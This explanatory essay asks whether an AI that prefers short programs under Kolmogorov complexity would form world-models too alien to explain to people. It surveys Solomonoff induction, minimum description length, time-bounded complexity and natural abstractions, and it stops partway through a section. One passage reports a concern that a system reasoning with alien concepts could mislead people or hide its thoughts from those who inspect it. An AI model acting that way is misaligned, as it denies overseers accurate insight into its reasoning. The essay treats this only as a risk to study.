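# Would an AI guided by Kolmogorov simplicity form models too alien to communicate to people?

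## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Any system that learns from observation has to choose between explanations that fit its observations equally well. Scientists and philosophers have long used Occam's razor, the rule of thumb that the simpler explanation is preferable, other things being equal. This rule gives little guidance without a definition of "simpler". In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a mathematical definition, now called Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That measure doesn't refer to human language or experience, so an artificial intelligence (AI) that used it to choose explanations might model the world in a way that allows short programs but that people cannot follow.

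The pseudonymous contributor TCB raised this worry on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, in the post *Occam's Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts*. The forum's index dates the post to 13 April 2011. TCB noted that people tend to call an explanation simple when they can put it briefly in words, and that how briefly they can put it depends on the concepts they already have. In a comment under the post, TCB wrote that human judgements of complexity are far from Kolmogorov complexity, so an AI that selected its models by Kolmogorov complexity would arrive at different models from ours, and that the disparity "would make it difficult for most humans to communicate with the AI".

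### The storm and the sea-dragon

TCB gives the example of a ship that sinks. "A storm destroyed it" is a shorter explanation than "a green scaly sea-dragon with three horns destroyed it." Among people who met such dragons all the time and never saw a storm, the dragon explanation would be shorter. They would have a word for the dragon (TCB suggests "blick") but would have to describe the storm as falling rain with strong gusts of wind and huge electrical discharges.

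An efficient code gives common words short codes and rare words long ones. A word that makes up one in every 1,024 words of a language takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. As an invented example, suppose "storm" is that common in English, and "green" takes 10 bits, "scaly" 14, "sea" 9, "dragon" 14, "three" 8 and "horns" 13. Describing the dragon in English then takes 68 bits. In the other language, "blick" takes 10 bits, and describing the storm takes nine main words at about 11 bits each, or about 99 bits.

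| Cause of the sinking | Cost in a language with "storm" | Cost in a language with "blick" |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 10 bits | 99 bits |
| Three-horned sea-dragon | 68 bits | 10 bits |

If each extra bit halves the initial probability a speaker gives an explanation, English speakers start out thinking the storm is 2^58 (about 290 quadrillion) times more likely than the dragon. Speakers of the other language favor the dragon by an even larger factor. Both groups may be reasoning well, since each language has short codes for what its speakers have actually encountered. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* (2021), a later LessWrong post, makes the same point about minds in general, saying that people most easily retrieve the features they often need, and that these features work like a programming language in which familiar situations have short descriptions.

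A speaker also needs to give the long description only once. An English speaker reporting two dragon attacks needs 136 bits to spell both out. Defining "blick" in 68 bits and then using the word twice takes 88 bits in total.

However, an idea that takes few words to state can still be complex. Eliezer Yudkowsky's older essay *Occam's Razor* explains that a brief label works only because the listener has already stored the complexity behind it. Norse villagers could explain lightning in a few words as the work of Thor, an angry and powerful agent, while Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism take years of schooling to get across. Yet a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is enormously easier to write than one that simulates an intelligent, emotional mind like Thor's.

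### Four measures of simplicity

**Kolmogorov complexity**, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a row of 10,000 ones. A short loop prints the row, and the only part of the program that grows with the row is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The digits of pi look patternless, but their complexity is nearly as low because a short program can generate as many of them as needed. Most strings have no such program, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, though the constant can be large.

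**Conditional complexity**, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Suppose y is a million-bit photograph too noisy to compress, and x is its negative. K(x) is then about a million bits, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to flip every bit of y. Conditional complexity is more useful than K(x) for the question of communication because it accounts for what the listener already knows. If y stands for everything the listener knows and x for a machine's model, K(x|y) is the minimum length of a message that would convey the model. It doesn't measure how hard that message would be to decode.

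**Minimum description length** is a rule for choosing the hypothesis that minimises the sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded with its help. Grünwald and Vitányi trace it to Jorma Rissanen's work in the 1970s. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. The hypothesis that the coin is fair takes almost no bits to state, but the data still take 1,000 bits to encode. A hypothesis that lists every toss takes 1,000 bits itself and leaves nothing to encode. The hypothesis that the coin lands heads nine times in ten takes about 10 bits to state, and an efficient code based on it compresses the tosses to about 469 bits. The total is about 480 bits, so the rule selects this hypothesis. The rule also rejects explanations that add length without compressing the data. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who explains the sequence 0101010101 by saying that a witch produced it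 must still spell out the whole sequence, so mentioning the witch only makes the message longer.

**The Solomonoff prior** turns program length into probability. Each program of length n gets a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus n, which is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. The weight of a string x is the sum over all programs p whose output begins with x:

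M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives a toy example in the programming language Python, in which a two-line program prints zeros forever and a six-line program prints ten zeros and then ones. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data. If the short one takes 20 bits and the long one 45 (again invented figures), the short one has 2 to the power of 25, or about 34 million, times the weight, so zero is by far the more probable next bit. If the next bit is a one, the short program is ruled out.

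A Solomonoff inductor is a learner that starts from this prior and updates on observations. It keeps every program that still fits them and averages the programs' predictions, rather than choosing one model. TCB's imagined AI selects a model, so it is closer to a learner that uses minimum description length.

No such ideal learner can exist as a working machine, because no program computes K for every string. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to go through the numbers in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. This second program consists of a search routine of fixed length plus the figure "one million", which takes about 40 bits. Unless the routine is enormous, the program is far shorter than a million bits, yet it prints a number that by definition no program that short can print. If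 the routine is enormous, a larger figure produces the same contradiction. A search can approach K from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but there is no general way to tell whether the latest one is the shortest. Compression software such as gzip gives a cruder estimate of K.

One commenter under TCB's post objected on these grounds that nobody uses Kolmogorov complexity at all. Another replied that it is computable for some hypotheses, and that people on the forum treat it as an object of study. Neth argues that no scientist or AI system could actually use the prior to make predictions, and that computable approximations to it need not agree with one another even in the long run. The worry therefore has two versions, one about the ideal learner and one about real trained networks, which at most approximate the ideal. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff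 Induction* (2025) classifies today's chatbots as such approximations, but a result about the ideal does not automatically apply to them.

### Four claims in one

TCB's comment runs together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The AI prefers models of low Kolmogorov complexity.
2. People judge simplicity by a different standard.
3. As a result, the AI and people arrive at different models of the world.
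4. The difference prevents them from communicating.

TCB argues that the AI would prefer models with simpler descriptions because they take less computation to reason with. That is a reason to prefer fast programs, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only a program's length. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is short, but it would not finish choosing its first move in any useful time. Every real learner has limited computation, so it would often do better with a longer program that runs quickly.

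In the main reply in the thread, a user called Manfred responded to the claim about people. He pointed out that "God did it" is about as short as an explanation gets, yet God is a very complicated concept, and Kolmogorov complexity measures the size of the concept, not the number of letters. TCB answered that the post was meant to explore how people judge complexity, not to defend natural language as a yardstick, and that if people's judgements were as far from Kolmogorov complexity as Manfred implied, that was exactly the reason for concern. Manfred replied that he had called natural language, not human understanding, out of line with description length. He thought human understanding was pretty good at judging it. With a little work, he argued, people can see that gravity is a simpler explanation than "intelligent falling", in which some mind pushes each object down, and that a real world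 is simpler than solipsism that happens to reproduce one. The thread shows no further answer from TCB.

Manfred's distinction is a good one, but his two examples are easy because in each, one hypothesis includes the other. The hypothesis that a mind pushes every object exactly as gravity would has to include the law of gravity, plus a mind. Solipsism that reproduces the whole world includes a description of the world, plus a dreamer. Anyone who notices this can rank the hypotheses without measuring anything. Most rival models do not nest like this, and the thread gives no support for ranking those beyond Manfred's confidence. There is also no single human standard of simplicity to compare with the machine's. Kornai (2021) observes in *Vocabulary* that neither linguistics nor psychology has a unified notion of simplicity.

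Even if the AI and people rank hypotheses differently at first, they may still form the same models, because evidence can outweigh a starting preference. The English speaker's 58-bit preference for storms disappears after 58 independent observations that are each twice as likely if dragons, rather than storms, are to blame. The difference in ranking lasts only where there is too little evidence or the evidence fits the competing hypotheses equally well.

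Conversely, an AI's models could diverge from ours even if it ranked hypotheses the same way we do. Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2022) asks whether artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas, would form concepts unlike ours. It gives reasons to expect this that don't depend on program length. For a given task, there may be concepts more useful than ours, and the true structure of the world may be very unlike our everyday picture of it. In either case, a learner's greater capability would itself lead it to concepts further from ours.

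TCB treats a similar understanding of the world as a precondition for communication. The same post suggests that one could explain an idea to somebody from a very different culture by building it up from widely shared words and metaphor, and it raises the question of whether designers should give an AI such a core vocabulary from the start. People with different models of the world do talk to each other, but their success depends on how different the models are and on the purpose of the conversation.

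### How different, and communication for what?

A machine's concept might differ from ours only in its label. If "blick" means "three-horned sea-dragon", for example, a dictionary entry is enough to explain it.

A concept may also be new to us but definable in our terms at a manageable length. "Blick" is like this for an English speaker who has never imagined such a beast. So are Maxwell's equations for someone who has yet to learn calculus, though they need a much longer explanation. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions and notes that when the old language can describe a new paradigm at all, the description is often too unwieldy to do justice to the paradigm's plausibility. Someone who hears a machine's theory in translation may therefore think it contrived, even though it is short and natural in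 the machine's own terms.

Other concepts may have no usable translation. Any computable concept can be described, because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand. But a description is unusable if it is too long to read, or if the reader can follow every step without understanding what the steps are for.

A single system could hold concepts of all these kinds. Del Rivo thinks it unlikely that an advanced AI that has learned to identify dogs or chairs would represent them in an alien way, since there may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people use. He does expect alien concepts in physics and mathematics, and notes that our concepts in fundamental physics have changed a great deal since the ancient Greeks, while our concept of a dog has hardly changed. He also expects new special-purpose concepts, like "pawn", which meant nothing before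 people invented chess. He bases these arguments on analogy with human history, without measurements of any AI.

Communication also has levels. At the lowest, both parties agree on what they are referring to, such as a particular ship. At the next, one party can answer the other's questions, such as whether the ship will survive the night. A system can do this reliably even if people can't understand its grounds for the answer. At the highest, it can explain its reasons so that the listener could check them or apply them to another ship. Del Rivo imagines a modern physicist who arrives in AD 500 with some electronics. She could show people which device she meant and tell them correctly what it would do next, but she would have great difficulty explaining how it worked.

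Concepts that differ only in label do not hinder communication at any of these levels, and definable ones only slow it down. Where no usable translation exists, pointing and answering may still be possible even though explanation is not. TCB hoped to communicate "intellectually" with an AI, which suggests explanation, and Del Rivo's concern with safety also calls for it. He fears that a system that reasons with alien concepts could easily mislead people, or hide its thoughts from those who inspect its internal workings. A listener who gets only answers can test them against what happens next, but cannot examine the reasoning before acting on it.

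## What would the shortest program for an AI's observations look like inside?

An AI that preferred short programs would need a language to write them in, and the choice of language affects which program is shortest. It helps to know how much that choice matters before asking whether the shortest program would contain anything like trees or people.

### Short on which machine?

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, because every language has some operations built in and leaves programmers to construct the rest. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

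|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run code written for another. Putting an interpreter for V, written in U's language, in front of the shortest program for x on V makes a program that outputs x on U. K_U(x) is therefore at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping the machines gives the corresponding limit in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so c doesn't either.

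A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can reverse a choice between two hypotheses. Suppose c is 100 bits, and on U hypothesis A takes 150 bits and hypothesis B takes 200. A learner that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit starts out favoring A by 2^50 to 1. On V, the theorem allows A to take as many as 250 bits and B as few as 100, so the learner could instead favor B by 2^150 to 1. The odds would then have shifted by a factor of 2^200, or 2^(2c), because changing machines can lengthen one hypothesis by c bits and shorten the other by c bits.

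The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", from 1955, shows what such a disagreement could look like. An emerald is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first observed after that date. English speakers find "grue" contrived because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps green and blue, would have to mention the date to define "green".

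Programs have the same symmetry. In the earlier Python example, the program that prints zeros forever was 25 bits shorter than the one that switches to ones after ten digits. On a machine with that switch built in, the switching program could instead be 25 bits shorter, and after ten zeros a learner that uses this machine would favor a one as the next digit by 2^25 to 1.

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that whether more data makes c negligible depends on what one holds fixed. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks toward zero as a sequence grows. But for a fixed sequence, one can always find two machines for which its complexity differs by any amount one likes. An AI at any given moment has a fixed, finite record of observations, so the second case applies to it and c may not be negligible.

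Kolmogorov complexity by itself doesn't make a model alien or familiar. If a reference machine had human concepts as its basic operations, human-sounding hypotheses would have short programs on it. An interpreter for that machine would amount to a dictionary of human concepts, and nobody knows how long that dictionary would be. Whether people's judgements of simplicity follow any single language of this sort is also an experimental question.

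### What more data settles

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Suppose that a program of 1,000 bits generates the AI's observations, and that μ(x) is the probability this program gives to a string x. The Solomonoff prior M includes that program with a weight of 2^(−1,000), so for every x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−1,000) × μ(x)

A prediction's log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the inductor's total loss never exceeds the true program's by more than 1,000 bits, however long the observations continue. If the true program is deterministic, its loss is zero, so the inductor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. The inductor loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, so it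 can do this at most 1,000 times.

Solomonoff's own bound applies to the squared gap between the inductor's probability that the next digit is a 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of these squares over all time is at most (ln 2)/2 times K(μ), or about 347 for a source of 1,000 bits. The sum can be finite only if the gaps shrink toward zero. Changing the reference machine adds at most c to K(μ), so it can delay convergence but not prevent it. If zeros keep coming, the learner that expected a one after ten zeros will eventually expect zeros.

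This guarantee covers only predictions. Suppose two programs print the same digits forever, and one is 500 bits long while the other is 520. Any observation that fits one fits the other, so updating changes both weights by the same factor, and the shorter program keeps its advantage of 2^20 to 1. On another machine, the other program might have that advantage and keep it. For instance, no sighting of a planet could decide between a program that calculates the planets' positions in the sky from their orbits around the Sun and one that calculates the same positions from a complicated set of motions around the Earth.

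Two ideal learners could thus agree on every forecast while their preferred programs contained different objects. If a person asked where Mars will be tomorrow, both would give the same reliable answer, but their explanations would differ.

Real learners lack even the guarantee about predictions. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for any predictor a computer can run, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it can never learn. Each digit in the sequence is whichever one the predictor considers no more likely than the other. A computer can produce the sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never gives the correct digit more than an even chance. Different predictors can fail on different sequences.

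Neth's point that computable approximations need not agree even in the long run is based on Putnam's construction. As Sterkenburg notes, Neth turns this into a dilemma for the theory's defenders. They appeal to convergence when critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and to approximations when critics object about computability, but they can't use both replies at once. Nothing in the theory ensures that two trained networks will ever make the same predictions, let alone use the same concepts.

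Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory. The inequality above requires only that the true program have positive weight, so the inductor would still converge if the weights had nothing to do with length, though with a different constant in the bound. He also argues that calling a real system an approximation to Solomonoff induction is nearly meaningless, because any computable method counts as one under some choice of universal machine and time limit. This weakens the classification of today's chatbots as such approximations, at least as a guide to their concepts, because the label doesn't constrain a chatbot's inductive bias at all until someone specifies the machine.

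### Why the program would look like noise

On any reference machine, the text of a shortest program contains almost no regularity. Let p be a shortest program for x, and let d be the length of the instruction "run the following program, then run its output". If a program q output p and were more than d bits shorter than p, then that instruction followed by q would output x in fewer bits than p, which is impossible because p is a shortest program for x.

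No compressor can shorten p, the shortest program, by more than d bits. If p had many more ones than zeros, or if some passage repeated, a compressor could produce a shorter program, so to a reader p would look like a record of coin tosses.

A shortest program has none of the redundancy that fills the theories people write for each other. A physics textbook introduces its symbols, names things consistently, and repeats important results in words. This redundancy lets readers notice misprints and guess the meaning of passages they only half understand.

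Text that looks like noise may still have familiar contents. A compressed physics textbook looks like noise, and decompressing it gives back ordinary English. A shortest program might likewise have a longer equivalent, with labelled variables and comments, that a person could read. But the definition of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't guarantee that the program divides into parts worth labelling, and there is no general procedure for finding a readable equivalent.

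Most of the program would be a record of noise rather than a theory of the world. It would have to reproduce the AI's observations exactly, including every random flicker in a camera's sensor, and random flickers can't be compressed. Anyone who wanted to learn the AI's picture of the world from the program would first have to separate the pattern from the noise.

### Separating pattern from noise

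Minimum description length uses a two-part code, which states a model and then the details the model leaves open. In the early 1970s Kolmogorov suggested using finite sets as the models. Such a set S contains all the strings that share some pattern, and the remaining detail is which of those strings matches the data. Specifying it takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S.

The earlier coin came up heads in 900 of 1,000 tosses. Specifying the set of all sequences of 1,000 tosses takes about 10 bits, and picking out the actual sequence from that set takes another 1,000. Specifying the set of sequences with exactly 900 heads takes about 20 bits, but picking out the actual sequence then takes only 464 more.

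The Kolmogorov structure function plots this trade-off. For each limit k on the complexity of the model, it gives the smallest amount of detail that any permitted model leaves over:

h(k) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ k }

For the coin, if the models specify only the number of tosses and the number of heads, the curve drops from 1,000 to 464 as k rises from about 10 to about 20, and raising k further gains nothing. Of the models that reach the lowest possible total, Grünwald and Vitányi take the simplest and call its shortest program the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic. This program contains the structure in the data, and the rest is random relative to that structure.

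A curve can also drop more than once. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, propose that several drops are the mark of emergence, in which a large system has properties that its parts lack, and they apply the idea to thermodynamics. A perfectly detailed film of a gas might have 1,000 frames of a million bits each. A model that gives only the gas's temperature and density rules out many films and saves some of the billion bits. A somewhat longer model that gives the laws of molecular motion saves far more, because the first frame then determines all the others and only a million bits of detail remain. The temperature model therefore produces an earlier drop in the curve, but the molecular laws give the lowest total of model and remaining detail.

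The method has a serious problem, though. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that if any set can be a model, the function classifies almost everything as noise. Suppose K(x) is 484 bits. A computer could run all programs of up to 484 bits side by side and list their outputs as they appear. A model could consist of that instruction plus a few bits that specify roughly how far to continue the list. The resulting set has nearly 2^484 members, so picking out x takes nearly 484 bits. The total description length is then about as low as possible, so the rule counts this model as nearly optimal even though it contains no information about coins or heads.

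In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács describes rare strings that escape the problem because their simplest adequate model is at least as complex as the string itself. Epstein argues that such strings never occur in nature, but his argument depends on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, a conjecture about how much information the physical world can contain about uncomputable mathematical sequences. His practical conclusion, that splitting data into model and noise requires restricting the permitted models, seems sound without the postulate. Statisticians make such a restriction when they consider only models that predict each digit from the previous few. The restriction partly determines what counts as a pattern, and an AI's restriction need not match ours.

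### Physics, a location and no trees

Conway's Game of Life is a convenient test of whether a shortest program would refer to everyday objects. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This rule produces stable blocks, blinking patterns, and "gliders", which are five-cell shapes that move diagonally across the grid.

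Suppose an AI watches a small window somewhere on a grid a billion cells wide and a billion high, and a simple formula set the starting pattern. The shortest program for its observations could consist of the rule, the formula and about 60 bits giving the window's position, with no description of gliders. If the starting pattern were random instead, an ideal learner could average over every possible start. That would take an enormous amount of computing time but hardly any extra program text, so the program still wouldn't need to describe gliders.

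The shortest program for a camera's view of our world might state the laws of physics, some initial conditions and the camera's location. Trees and people would emerge as the program ran, but no part of its code would describe them. Finding the trees would require a second program that picks them out of an enormous array of particle positions. The length of the shortest such program is the conditional complexity of the concept "tree" given the physics, and it could be large even if the physics is short.

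This conclusion depends on what the AI observes. Suppose it sees only a thermometer and a pressure gauge on a sealed container of gas. A one-line law, that pressure is proportional to temperature, predicts the gauge about as well as a simulation of all the molecules. The laws of molecular motion take more bits to state, and any improvement in prediction would save fewer bits than they add. The shortest program for this AI's observations would contain pressure and temperature but no molecules.

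The shortest program uses microscopic laws when the observations are so detailed or varied that one set of laws can replace a great many separate regularities. An ideal learner with cameras, telescopes and laboratory records might well have such observations, provided our world has short laws. A learner with only gauge readings would have concepts much more like an engineer's. Theories of natural latents and of condensation address when two learners with similar data must end up with matching variables.

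An ideal learner also might not describe the world from an objective, third-person standpoint. A Solomonoff inductor predicts its own inputs, and it may not do so by discovering physics and then adding its own location, which is how educated people think of the world. People have a strong incentive to think in terms that don't depend on one person's viewpoint, because they have to talk to each other. Two people in the same room see a table from different angles, and a description of one person's visual field would be useless to the other. The word "table" works for both of them because it leaves the angle out. A solitary predictor has no such incentive, so it might build its whole ontology around its own stream of inputs.

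Compression can partly replace that incentive. A camera that moves around a room for an hour at 25 frames per second records 90,000 views, and describing the room's three-dimensional layout and the camera's path takes much less data than storing each view separately. The saving is smaller for a sensor that never moves, but an AI with a mobile body would probably find it useful to model persistent objects even if it never spoke to anyone. Both arguments are speculative, and neither establishes how much of our objectivity comes from the need to communicate.

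### Charging for running time

The program that simulates every particle wins only because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Several alternatives charge for time. Levin's measure, written Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that output x of [length of p + log₂(number of steps p takes)]

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) builds a similar penalty into a learner's starting probabilities, so anything that no method can compute quickly gets a low probability.

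For example, simulating a glider by updating every cell of a grid a million cells on each side for a million steps takes about 2^60 operations, which adds 60 bits to Kt. A program that stores the glider's shape and speed can calculate its final position directly in perhaps 2^10 operations, which adds only 10 bits. Storing the concept of a glider therefore lowers Kt if it lengthens the program by less than 50 bits, which is easily done because the shape fits in a three-by-three square of cells.

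But a logarithm is a mild penalty. On a crowded grid, a catalogue of hundreds of patterns and their collision results might take thousands of bits and could save at most about 60, so Kt would again favor brute-force simulation. A strict time limit has a much stronger effect because it rules out the simulation, and real learners face strict limits.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study learners with such a limit. They consider only programs that finish within a time T, and among these they find the program P that minimises

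length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

Minimum description length can be applied with a time limit. Among the programs that run within the limit, we choose the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and log 1/P(X), where X is the data and P(X) is the probability that the program gives to it. The length of the chosen program is called the data's epiplexity, and it measures the structure that a learner with this time budget can extract. The second term, log 1/P(X), measures what still looks random to that learner.

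The game-playing system AlphaZero shows why the deadline matters. It learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. A short program containing the rules and the training procedure could regenerate everything it learned, so its knowledge has low Kolmogorov complexity. But running that program would take thousands of hours on specialised chips. A learner that must move soon does better to store megabytes of knowledge about openings and the relative values of the pieces. Human players also lack the time to search every continuation, and they too talk about openings and the values of pieces.

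A learner with limited time can also miss patterns that the ideal learner would find. A cryptographic random number generator expands a short secret key into a long string of digits. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and the key are enough to reproduce it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a suitably secure generator, the output looks almost completely random to any learner with a realistic time limit. We may be unable to discover such a pattern ourselves, but an ideal learner could easily communicate it by telling us the key, which we could check by running the generator.

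Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner too slow to simulate the Game of Life would have to learn what kinds of moving objects appear in it, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. They haven't proved this for the Game of Life, but they tested the idea on simpler systems called elementary cellular automata. Each is a single row of cells, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repetitive behavior, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, they made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces glider-like patterns, they kept improving slowly and stored a great deal of structure.

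In another experiment with rule 54, the researchers compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and it stored more structure as computing power increased. Above a threshold of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it, and the total description length and the stored structure both dropped sharply. This was probably because the step-by-step model had found the short brute-force solution.

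On this task, a model with limited computation had to store complicated high-level knowledge, which more computation made unnecessary. The measurements show only how much structure the models stored; that it consisted of gliders and collision rules is inferred from how the system behaves. Finzi and colleagues consider the sudden drop unusual, and they expect extra computation to reveal more structure in natural data at realistic compute budgets.

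This somewhat eases the worry about alien models. The ideal learner might do without objects because it has enough computing power to simulate everything. People and real networks don't, so both have reason to store high-level patterns. They may store different ones, though, because the most useful patterns depend on the time available and on how the data arrive. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, putting the final position before the moves made the models store more structure than the usual order did. Those models were also clearly better at judging which side was ahead, although they were no better at chess puzzles. A real learner's concepts may therefore depend on the order of its data, even though that order barely affects the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

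### What people want, and what counts as a mistake

An AI would have to model people, and we usually explain each other by separating what someone wants from how well they pursue it. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), ask whether a learner that prefers simple hypotheses would find that separation. They assume the learner already knows a person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. It then has to split the policy into a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior.

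Suppose a chess player carelessly leaves her queen undefended. We would say that she wanted to win and made a mistake. But other splits predict exactly the same move:

- She has no goals, and her planner simply produces her actual moves whatever the reward function is.
- She values making precisely the moves she makes, and she plans perfectly.
- She values avoiding precisely those moves, and she plans so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

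Each of these degenerate splits is nearly as simple as any split that fits her behavior can be. In any such split, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, so the split can't be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three splits above, so none of them is much more complex than the policy. Similarly, reversing both the reward function and the planner in the correct split produces a split of nearly equal complexity in which she wants the exact opposite.

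The sensible split, by contrast, has to specify which moves were mistakes and how bad they were. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, with examples but no proof, that this takes a lot of extra information. Irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, for example, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include countless details like this. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and individuals change their minds depending on the order of the questions. If the sensible split took 1,000 bits more than a degenerate one, a simplicity prior would give it 2^1,000 times less weight.

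More observations of her behavior wouldn't help, because all the splits predict the same actions, just as the two accounts of the planets predicted the same observations. Penalizing running time doesn't obviously help either, since the degenerate splits take hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

The result depends on the reference machine. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, in which the simple operations that build the degenerate splits add at most a small constant number of bits. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the theorem fails in a language rigged to encode the sensible split as a single "0", and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. As with grue, one could choose a machine on which the human answer is short, but one would need to know that answer already.

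The learner in this setup also sees only behavior. An AI that could examine the player's brain might find separate mechanisms for evaluating positions and for searching through moves, which would be evidence against the hypothesis that she has no goals. But it would still have to decide which mechanism expresses what she wants and which one interferes with it. People often agree about such cases, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that come from neither simplicity nor observation.

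## When can two good compressors translate each other's concepts?

Two ideal learners that prefer different programs might still share some concepts, either because any search for short programs finds those concepts early or because the data have only one short summary. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the first reason to argue that extraterrestrials would think much as we do, and that we could therefore converse with them if they wanted to cooperate.

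### Minsky's search through small machines

Minsky set out to list all possible computer programs in order of size and see what they did. He wrote them as Turing machines, imaginary computers that each follow a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols. The number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, so Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow got through only the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one.

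Minsky concluded from this that if relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the things are probably identical. He called this the "sparseness principle". There are few short sets of rules, and each can have an enormous number of consequences, so if we change one consequence slightly, we will seldom find another short set of rules that produces the altered version. Suppose we try to remove the number 4 from arithmetic. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5, 7 and 9 have to be even, and once everything is consistent again we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead declare 139 and 145 to be the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 plus 5 equals 3, which makes the system useless for keeping track of real things.

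Minsky thought the principle also explains why people can trust each other's words. Two people might in theory attach different meanings to "green" without ever noticing. But one of those meanings would probably be vastly more complicated than the other, so both would have learned the simpler one first.

Minsky also argued from scarcity. Every mind has limited space and time, so he expected all minds to economize by thinking in terms of objects, causes and goals. For example, a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets. A mind that didn't group the features into objects would never meet the same subset twice, so it couldn't learn from experience.

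The search went through machines in order of size, and the Solomonoff prior also favors small programs, so Minsky's result is directly relevant to a learner that uses that prior. But he and Bobrow examined only a few thousand machines, all in one formalism, and something other than counting might come first on a reference machine with different basic operations. Minsky himself called his arguments very weak. He expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. He also warned that an idea that feels simple to us may depend on elaborate machinery in the brain. For example, standing on two feet feels easy to us, but some aliens might find it astonishing. His argument makes a good case that other minds would share our arithmetic, but a much weaker case that they would share our concept of a tree.

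### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a hypothesis that does extend to trees. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail but keeps what matters for predicting other things. An astronomer can treat a star as a single point with a mass, because the arrangement of the star's atoms makes no noticeable difference to any planet's orbit. The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

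1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything about the system that affects things far away from it.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of other minds, including artificial ones, learn to use approximately the same summaries.

Mathematics alone can't establish these claims, because they are about the actual world. But it can address the narrower question of whether one mind's summary can be computed from another's when both have summarized the same data well.

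### Two inductors in a bar

Imagine that a Solomonoff inductor at a bar in a foreign country points at another patron's unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender, also a Solomonoff inductor, brings what the customer expected.

This is puzzling because one example can't teach a category from scratch. The drink on the next table might be an example of a blue drink, or of a drink with 10 percent alcohol. If the customer sorts drinks by color and the bartender sorts them by strength, the bartender could bring a pink drink with the same alcohol content. Most results about Kolmogorov complexity don't help here, because they concern the length of a whole program, and the customer's categories are only parts of one.

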